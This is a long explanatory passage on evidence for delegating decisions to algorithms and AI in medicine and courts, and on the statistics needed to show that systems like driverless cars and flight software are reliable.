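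IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to recommend cancer treatments. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one case, the system suggested treating a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said that this patient was an invented test case, and STAT's report did not show that any real patient was harmed. According to the documents, the problem was that the system had been trained on a small number of invented patients and the treatment preferences of a few specialists.

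Watson's agreement with doctors varied widely across published studies. Its recommendations matched those of a panel of doctors in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases in Bengaluru, India, but matched the treatment actually given in about 49% of 656 colon cancer cases at a Korean hospital. The studies didn't measure whether patients did better, so neither figure shows who was right. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022.

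The clinic lacked several things that had made the quiz manageable. IBM's engineers could develop Watson using thousands of old *Jeopardy!* questions, each with a known answer that was usually written down somewhere. A cancer case has no known correct answer, and it may take years to learn whether a treatment worked. A quiz question is complete in a sentence or two, while a patient's history is scattered across notes, scans and test results. Watson could also skip a quiz question when its confidence was low, but a patient still needs treatment in that case.

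### Do such failures need an opponent?

Watson made its mistakes without anyone trying to fool it, whereas KataGo's losses came from a determined search for its weaknesses. One view is therefore that the Go results matter for fraud, war and computer security, where opponents also search for weaknesses, but much less for reading medical scans, where nobody is trying to fool the software. The other view is that rare but natural cases can expose the same kind of weakness.

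A little arithmetic helps to separate the two. Let *q* be the share of cases that fall into a program's blind spot. Then:

overall failure rate = *q* × failure rate in the blind spot + (1 − *q*) × failure rate elsewhere

Suppose one ordinary Go game in 100,000 produced a dangerous ring, and KataGo lost 97% of those games. It would then lose about one game in 100,000 because of rings, and no one would notice. An opponent who can steer every game toward a ring raises *q*, the share of games with a dangerous ring, to nearly 1. KataGo then loses about 97% of its games, even though the program is no weaker than before.

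KataGo's history supports the first view. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Training their best attacker took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single high-end graphics processor. Rings are unlikely to cause problems for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games.

Evidence from Go also supports the second view. In a "ladder", one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, and whether the group escapes can depend on a single stone far away. Beginners learn to read ladders early, yet the conventional network that Ju and colleagues tested judged them correctly only 59% of the time in games between human players, with no attacker involved. Their mixed design reached 80%. KataGo's developer gave it hand-written information about ladders, which suggests that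 the weakness against rings lasted so long because rings were too rare for programmers to notice the problem, whereas ladders turn up in ordinary games.

Even programs with excellent records can be wrong surprisingly often in normal play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a study of Awari, an African board game that computers have solved completely. Two top programs that experts had thought almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Most of those errors may have been small, so the study shows hidden mistakes but not necessarily disastrous ones.

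Medical scans provide a closer test. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients in its data had already been treated, so their X-rays showed a drainage tube. Given one X-ray with a collapsed lung and one without, the program scored the collapsed lung higher about 94% of the time if that patient had a tube, but only 77% of the time if not. Doctors most need to find the patients without a tube. These cases were fairly common in practice, and no opponent had chosen them. The overall score hid the weakness because the test data contained too many easy cases.

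Serious failures can happen without an opponent, but the natural examples are mostly less extreme than KataGo's collapse from near-certain victory to near-certain defeat. Without an opponent, the danger depends on how often the blind spot comes up and how much harm it does, and developers can look for it before patients or customers encounter it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches directly for situations in which a game-playing program does badly, without having to train an attacker. Such a search can reveal a weakness, but estimating how many of a hospital's patients it will affect requires data from that hospital.

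An opponent is also easy to overlook. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2019 that people might alter medical images to get insurers to pay for treatment. A scan-reading program that may face no opponent when a hospital uses it for diagnosis could face a determined one when an insurer uses it to approve claims.

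## How well do computers decide about patients and defendants?

Psychologists were comparing expert judgment with simple calculations decades before IBM applied Watson to cancer care. The calculations usually did at least as well. Researchers now run similar comparisons in hospitals and courts, where it is often hard to find out whether the person or the computer was right.

### Formulas and expert judgment

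In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would commit another crime. A formula is any fixed rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction. In nearly every study, the formula did as well as the experts or better.

Later studies "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way", Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 of them in a meta-analysis, published in 2000. Grove and Meehl had given the count in a 1996 summary:

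| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Experts clearly more accurate | 8 |

On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. More experienced experts did no better against them, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material. In most of the eight studies the experts won, they had information the formula lacked. A tie is also a good result for a formula, because a formula costs almost nothing to use and always gives the same answer for the same facts.

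The formulas didn't have to be sophisticated. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes looked at models that multiply each fact *x* by a weight *w* and add up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes showed that equal weights often work about as well, once all the facts are on a common scale and scored so that higher values predict higher outcomes. In one example, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. The judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding up the ten facts with equal weights gave 0.60. A formula that copied the judges' own weighting reached 0.50, because it used the same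 weights every time and the judges did not. Dawes concluded that people are better at choosing which facts matter than at combining them.

Doctors have done better against formulas when diagnosing patients in person. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that such rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgment. A rule that missed fewer cases generally raised more false alarms, and vice versa. Doctors probably do better in person partly because they can notice things during an examination that no one has entered into the formula.

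### The broken leg

Meehl himself made the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, so the observer should ignore its prediction.

The example works because the fact is certain and obviously decisive. Experts often overrule formulas for much weaker reasons. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 of 100 cases. Overruling it increases the number of correct answers only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong. An expert who overrules 20 answers can at best match the formula's accuracy, and only by catching all 10 errors.

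Several studies have checked how well experts choose when to overrule a formula or test. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described one in *Science* in 1989. A formula detected progressive brain damage from test scores with 83% accuracy, while experienced clinicians who saw the same scores were right 58% of the time. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answer, they reached 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting it. In a 2018 study of 15 companies, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who more often overruled a job test's recommendations hired workers who quit sooner.

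In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found the same pattern among bail judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Some judges evidently notice things that are missing from the data, but a court would have to measure each judge's record to know which ones.

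### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest medical evidence for computers comes from reading images. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

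| Result | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that covers all three published analyses of the trial.

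Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. They matter because they reveal cancers that the readers missed without knowing it. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This range rules out an increase of more than 18%, just inside the 20% limit, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

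The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the AI group's figure is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumors that the radiologists found early, and others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

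In the trial, the software's choice of one or two readers took effect automatically, so the results support delegating that choice. They don't show what would happen if the software cleared women by itself.

### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software called IDx-DR that looks for this damage without a doctor reading the images. (Abràmoff founded the company that developed it.)

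The trial's design was unusually strict. Before it began, the developers froze the software and agreed on thresholds of above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity. Ordinary staff at ten primary care offices took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers also took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients, which experts at a reading center in Wisconsin graded to provide the reference diagnosis.

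Of the 900 people who enrolled, 819 had fully analyzable results. The software detected more than mild disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not. After adjustment for how the researchers had recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates exceeded their thresholds, though the true sensitivity could be a little below 85%.

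The researchers also checked whether missing data could have made the software seem more accurate than it was. Forty participants had no complete reference diagnosis. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software gave no diagnosis for another 33 people, reporting that their photographs were too poor to use.

The software's sensitivity in the trial, which took place in real clinics, was ten percentage points lower than the 97% an almost identical version had reached on a laboratory dataset. The experts who graded the laboratory dataset saw only the images that the software analyzed, so they couldn't catch disease outside those images.

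In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the result. This was reasonable partly because a false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, who checks before treating anyone. Misses are more serious, but the software detected all 16 cases of the most advanced form of the disease. The human alternative was also weak. In earlier studies with other patients, ophthalmologists had detected between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard, and many patients never saw an ophthalmologist.

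The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's results and reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that in a later randomized trial of young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI examination completed their screening, but only 22% of the comparison group did.

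The 2018 trial measured agreement with expert graders, not whether patients kept their sight. The software also tests for only one disease. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about 2 of the 819 patients may have had glaucoma that it did not flag, so a clinic can't treat a "not detected" result as a complete eye examination.

### Language models on written cases

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can try to diagnose almost any case that a doctor can describe in text. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on five written cases that asked what to do next for a patient. Its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary references and 41% for doctors who could consult GPT-4, an older model. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, but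 with so few cases the confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

Other comparisons show even wider gaps. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists tested on 302 of those cases did so 15.9% of the time. It also reports that a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on a set of 56 difficult cases. The doctors in the Microsoft comparison had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so their score is a poor guide to how well doctors diagnose in a hospital.

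Some researchers have tried to make the cases more realistic. MIRA, a system from German universities, takes a history, orders tests and plans treatment inside a simulated hospital record. The Decoder reported that it reached the documented diagnosis 88.9% of the time on more than 500 cases built from real emergency records. A second AI played the patient and shared only what was in the record. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* noted as a limitation that both MIRA and Google's AMIE had faced simulated patients who communicated only in text.

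*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that these comparisons are scientifically invalid because another clinician has already examined the patient and written the summary. That goes too far, since reading records is part of a doctor's job and the results are good evidence about how well that part is done. But a written case does leave out much of the work, including deciding which questions to ask and which symptoms to record.

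Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 79 real patients at a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors each suggested diagnoses at three stages, and two other doctors rated the suggestions without knowing who had made them. The figures show how often the suggestions included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
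| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First doctor's examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better doctor shrank from 11 points to 4 as more information came in. Because the study had only 79 patients, the confidence interval for the model's score on arrival is wide, from about 54% to 76%. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives slightly different numbers from the version in *Science*, with 67% for the model in early cases and about 50% to 55% for the doctors. Newer models are stronger than o1, which dates from 2024. But no one treated a patient on o1's advice, and emergency doctors often have to decide what to do right away, before they know the exact diagnosis.

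### Language models and real patients

Results with real patients have been less dramatic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories by text chat from people with urgent complaints at a primary care practice. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, although it couldn't see the patients' medical records. The researchers designed the study to test whether such conversations were feasible and safe, and call for larger comparisons.

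A study in Nigeria suggests why ratings of written notes can mislead. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics drafted a plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor on site also examined and treated each patient, then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. For a sample of patients, three academic doctors rated the same plans from the notes alone.

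The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and liked the feedback. The academic doctors also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the model's recommendations were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from those doctors' choices as toward them. Laboratory tests supported the doctors on site. The feedback removed some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary ones for anemia and urinary infections, and it did not help the health workers detect significantly more cases of these conditions. A model can make a note more complete and consistent without correcting a mistake the health worker made during the examination.

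Evidence from Kenya shows a similar gap between notes and outcomes. In an earlier study without random assignment, doctors rated notes from visits to Penda Health clinics and found fewer errors when clinicians had a language model's help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimated that, at Penda, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

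Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial at 16 of the network's clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Notes were again better with the model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign of harm and is consistent with a modest benefit, but it doesn't confirm the large benefit that the ratings had suggested.

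Computers have brought clearer gains in narrower tasks. In a small randomized trial in 2023, people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. Medical Economics reports that they reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Data on reoffending exist only for the defendants whom judges released, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

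Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 60 and jails 40. Police later arrest 12 of the 60 for new crimes. An algorithm would also release 60 people, but not the same ones.

| Who would release them | Defendants | New arrests if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm | 45 | 6 |
| Judge only | 15 | 6 |
| Algorithm only | 15 | Unknown (0 to 15) |
| Neither | 25 | Unknown, but irrelevant here |

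The judge's choices led to 12 arrests. The algorithm's would have led to between 6 and 21, depending on how many of the 15 people whom only the algorithm would release were then arrested. If those 15 behaved like the 45 in the first row, about 2 of them would be arrested, and the algorithm's total would be 8. But the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, which Meehl would call a broken leg. If 6 or more of the 15 would have been arrested, the algorithm has no advantage.

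### Bail in New York and Wisconsin

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City. They partly got around the problem by using differences in leniency between judges, who are assigned to defendants largely by chance.

In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court. A stricter judge with a similar mix of cases releases 80, and 15 fail to return. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail. If 6 of those 10 failed to return, the algorithm's 80 releases would include 12 failures, three fewer than the stricter judge's. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge released all 90 people. But the method can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge,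 not one that releases people whom every judge would jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. For the New York data, they used "crime" mainly to mean failing to appear in court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. These estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records.

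Imai and co-authors analyzed a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not in others. The assessment scores defendants using their age and eight facts about their criminal history and current charge. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and release without payment.

Random assignment lets researchers measure a change in false alarms without knowing how many there are. The two groups of cases should contain the same unknown share of defendants who would stay out of trouble. If the judge releases 60 such people per 100 defendants without the advice and 63 with it, the advice must have prevented three false alarms per 100.

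In data from 1,891 first arrests, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. The judge went against them in just over 30% of cases, and seeing them raised the judge's agreement with them by only 5.6 percentage points.

The researchers also asked what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. Because it never did, they could calculate only a range of possible results, like the 6 to 21 arrests in the example above. Even in its best case, the algorithm would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. The researchers weighted a false alarm at anywhere from a hundredth of a miss to 100 times a miss, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any weight. The judge was clearly better when a false alarm counted at least 1.78 times as much as a miss. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same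 facts. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges at the same level of strictness, so their result depends on how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk. The Wisconsin recommendations combined risk scores with a local policy whose cutoff for cash bail was stricter than the judge's. A system can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. In that case, changing the cutoff might help more than changing the algorithm.

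The New York algorithm was also more elaborate and learned from a huge number of local cases, while the Wisconsin tool adds up points for a few facts about each defendant. One study was mainly about predicting missed court dates, and the other about predicting new crimes. Together they suggest that a well-built algorithm could rank defendants better than many judges do, but that giving judges an existing tool may change little. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, also concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

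### Which studies can support delegation

Studies in which a program advises clinicians don't show how well it would do if decisions were delegated to it. Clinicians may do well because they catch the program's mistakes, and they may do poorly with advice from a program that would do well alone. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

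| Study design | Examples | What good results can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Written or simulated cases | MIRA, o1-preview | A study with real patients |
| Past records of real people | o1 in the emergency department, New York bail | A trial of the system as an adviser |
| Random assignment of advice | Kenyan clinics, Wisconsin bail | Using the system as an adviser |
| System tested alone in its intended setting, with preset thresholds | IDx-DR | Delegation in that setting, if errors are limited and someone can correct them |
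| Random assignment of the decision itself | Insulin doses, one or two readers in Sweden | Delegation of that particular decision |

The last two designs are easier to use in medicine than in court, because a reading center can check every retina but no expert can establish what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A court could fill in the missing row of the bail example by releasing a random sample of the defendants whom the algorithm would release but the judge would jail. Judges would have good reason to refuse to release defendants they believe are dangerous, so such a trial is realistic mainly for minor charges, and its results would not show how the algorithm performs on serious ones.

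## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

The 819-patient trial of the eye-disease software IDx-DR was large enough to measure a sensitivity of about 87% to within several percentage points. A trial of that size would be far too small for a system whose failures have to be very rare. A system that fails once in 10,000 decisions would make 819 decisions without a failure about 92% of the time. One that fails once in a million would do so 99.9% of the time, so a perfect record would hardly help to tell the two apart.

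### The zero-failure rule

The simplest reliability test is to run a system many times and accept it only if it never fails. If each trial independently fails with probability *p*, then *n* trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester wants a run of successes so long that a system with failure rate *p* would be unlikely to manage it. If "unlikely" means 5%, then:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

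*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials required |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

If a system passes the test, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below *p*. This means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or more would pass at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system is good enough also depends on what the tester knew about it beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

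If the system fails during the test, supporting the same claim takes more trials, about 4.7/*p* in total with one failure and about 6.3/*p* with two. The tester also has to set the number of trials in advance. Someone who extends the test after every failure until the results support the claim will pass more than 5% of bad systems.

Zero-failure tests can also reject reliable systems. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish the consumer's risk, that an unreliable system passes, from the producer's risk, that a reliable one fails. The zero-failure rule limits only the consumer's risk. A system ten times as reliable as required would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/*p* trials and being rejected. Allowing one failure in 4.7/*p* trials cuts that chance to 8% but takes 58% more trials.

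### How many miles without a death?

The best-known use of the rule is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

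A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode in six years. But 10,000 cars would need only about six weeks, as Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out. Companies can therefore collect the evidence fairly quickly once thousands of cars are on the road, but regulators would like to have it before then. (The next section covers how far driverless cars have now driven.)

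Even 275 million miles would be enough only for an exceptionally safe car. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of causing none and passing the test. A car that was 20% safer would have a 9% chance. To have an 80% chance, a car would have to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers.

### Why small improvements are so hard to show

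A fairer test would allow some deaths, as long as there were fewer than human drivers would have caused. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a car that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to pass such a test.

Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. The safer cars' count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.6, roughly the square root of 43. Showing an improvement with 95% confidence requires a count at least 1.645 standard deviations below 54, or about 43 or fewer. Because the safer cars average 43, they would meet that threshold only about half the time.

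Giving them an 80% chance takes about 11 billion miles. If *H* is the human death rate and *λ* the car's, the required distance is:

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of passing at 80%. The difference between the two rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the distance the cars must drive. If the cars were 5% safer instead of 20%, they would have to drive 215 billion miles, which would take the 100-car fleet nearly 10,000 years.

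The distances are much shorter for injuries and crashes, because these happen far more often than deaths.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement over human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

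A company could therefore show that its cars cause fewer crashes long before anyone could tell whether they cause fewer deaths.

### A billion hours without a catastrophe

Aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is harder still to verify by testing. The zero-failure rule would require about 3 billion failure-free hours, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate them.

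The target is less strict than it may look. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered whether any shortcut could make such testing practical (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). One idea is to fix each bug as it appears, track how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet a flight-control target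 after testers removed 23 bugs. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Bug-fixing gives diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while its average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

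Butler and Finelli also rejected letting several separately written programs vote, because showing that the programs won't fail together takes as much testing as showing that one program won't fail.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that handle inputs slowly. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so a tiny failure rate per hour requires a far tinier one per input. If a system handled only one input a day, and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from over a million years to about 16 months. They set this case aside because they were interested in fast control systems, but many decisions that people now consider delegating are slow in this sense. A program that reads mammograms makes one decision per woman every year or two, and a computer can read stored images very quickly. The difficulty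 is then finding 3 million images for which someone knows the right answer.

Regulators have mostly avoided relying on such numbers. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the guidance for certifying airliner software concentrated on good development practice and set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could give a trustworthy estimate. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free tests can support a claim of that failure rate, and other equipment has to provide the rest of the plant's safety.

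Extremely reliable software may still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can confirm such reliability only after a great deal of real use. Computers are much faster more than 30 years later, but that doesn't shorten the time an airliner needs to build up flight hours.

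### What a perfect record predicts

Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely it is to keep going.

If a program fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, it survives *t* hours with probability e^(−*λt*). Nobody knows *λ*, so suppose that every value seemed equally plausible before the test. A program with a high *λ* would probably have failed by now. After *T* hours without a failure, each value of *λ* therefore gets a weight of e^(−*λT*). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours, using these weights, gives a simple result:

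chance of surviving another *t* hours = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. A period without failures supports only even odds of another period of the same length, so engineers would have to observe a billion hours without a failure to get even odds for the next billion.

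Engineers know a lot about a program they have designed, so they don't start from ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this earlier evidence should count, but they show how strong it has to be. If a company tests a program for 1,000 hours and then claims even odds that it will survive a million, the company must have believed essentially the same thing before the test, because the test adds almost no evidence for the claim.

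### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics can combine earlier evidence with test results. Before the test, an assessor judges how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior), then updates those probabilities using the results. Good earlier evidence can shorten a test considerably.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a new car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. The most pessimistic way to spread the remaining 10% is to assume that, if the car isn't that safe, it is very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds in favor of the car are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each stretch of driving without a death changes the odds as follows:

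new odds = old odds × (chance that the safe car causes no death / chance that the unsafe car causes no death)

Over 69 million miles, the safe car would cause no death about 99% of the time and the unsafe car about 47% of the time. The ratio is 2.1, and 9 × 2.1 is about 19. So 69 million miles would be enough, which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the prior. Zhao and colleagues calculated the 10% and 90% cases below, and the same formula gives the others.

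| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers | Miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

A company that is already 95% sure its car is reliable enough doesn't have to do any test driving, so anyone checking its claim should ask what that confidence is based on. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simulations or from checks on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop.

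A company's track record can also provide evidence of reliability, but the evidence is usually weak. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. This figure assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones and that all ten met their targets. For extremely reliable systems, confirming that they met their targets would take an enormous amount of use.

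A less obvious form of overconfidence is a prior that specifies more than the assessor can justify. The assessor may be able to defend a single figure, such as 90%, but not a full curve giving a probability for every possible failure rate. Statisticians often fill in the rest with a mathematically convenient curve. When a test produces few or no failures, that arbitrary choice can determine the result.

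Conservative Bayesian methods avoid this. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach. The assessor states only what the evidence supports. Of the curves that fit those statements, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence. This is why the example assumed that an unsafe car would be only slightly worse than human drivers. If the car were much more dangerous, it would probably have killed someone within 69 million miles, so the clean record is stronger evidence against that possibility.

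The conservative method can require much more driving when deaths occur. To claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles with a 90% prior, compared with 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, because so many deaths are hard to reconcile with the belief that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers. The method also protects only against unjustified detail in the prior, so if the assessor should have said 50% instead of 90%, the result will still be too optimistic.

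### Tests that differ from real use

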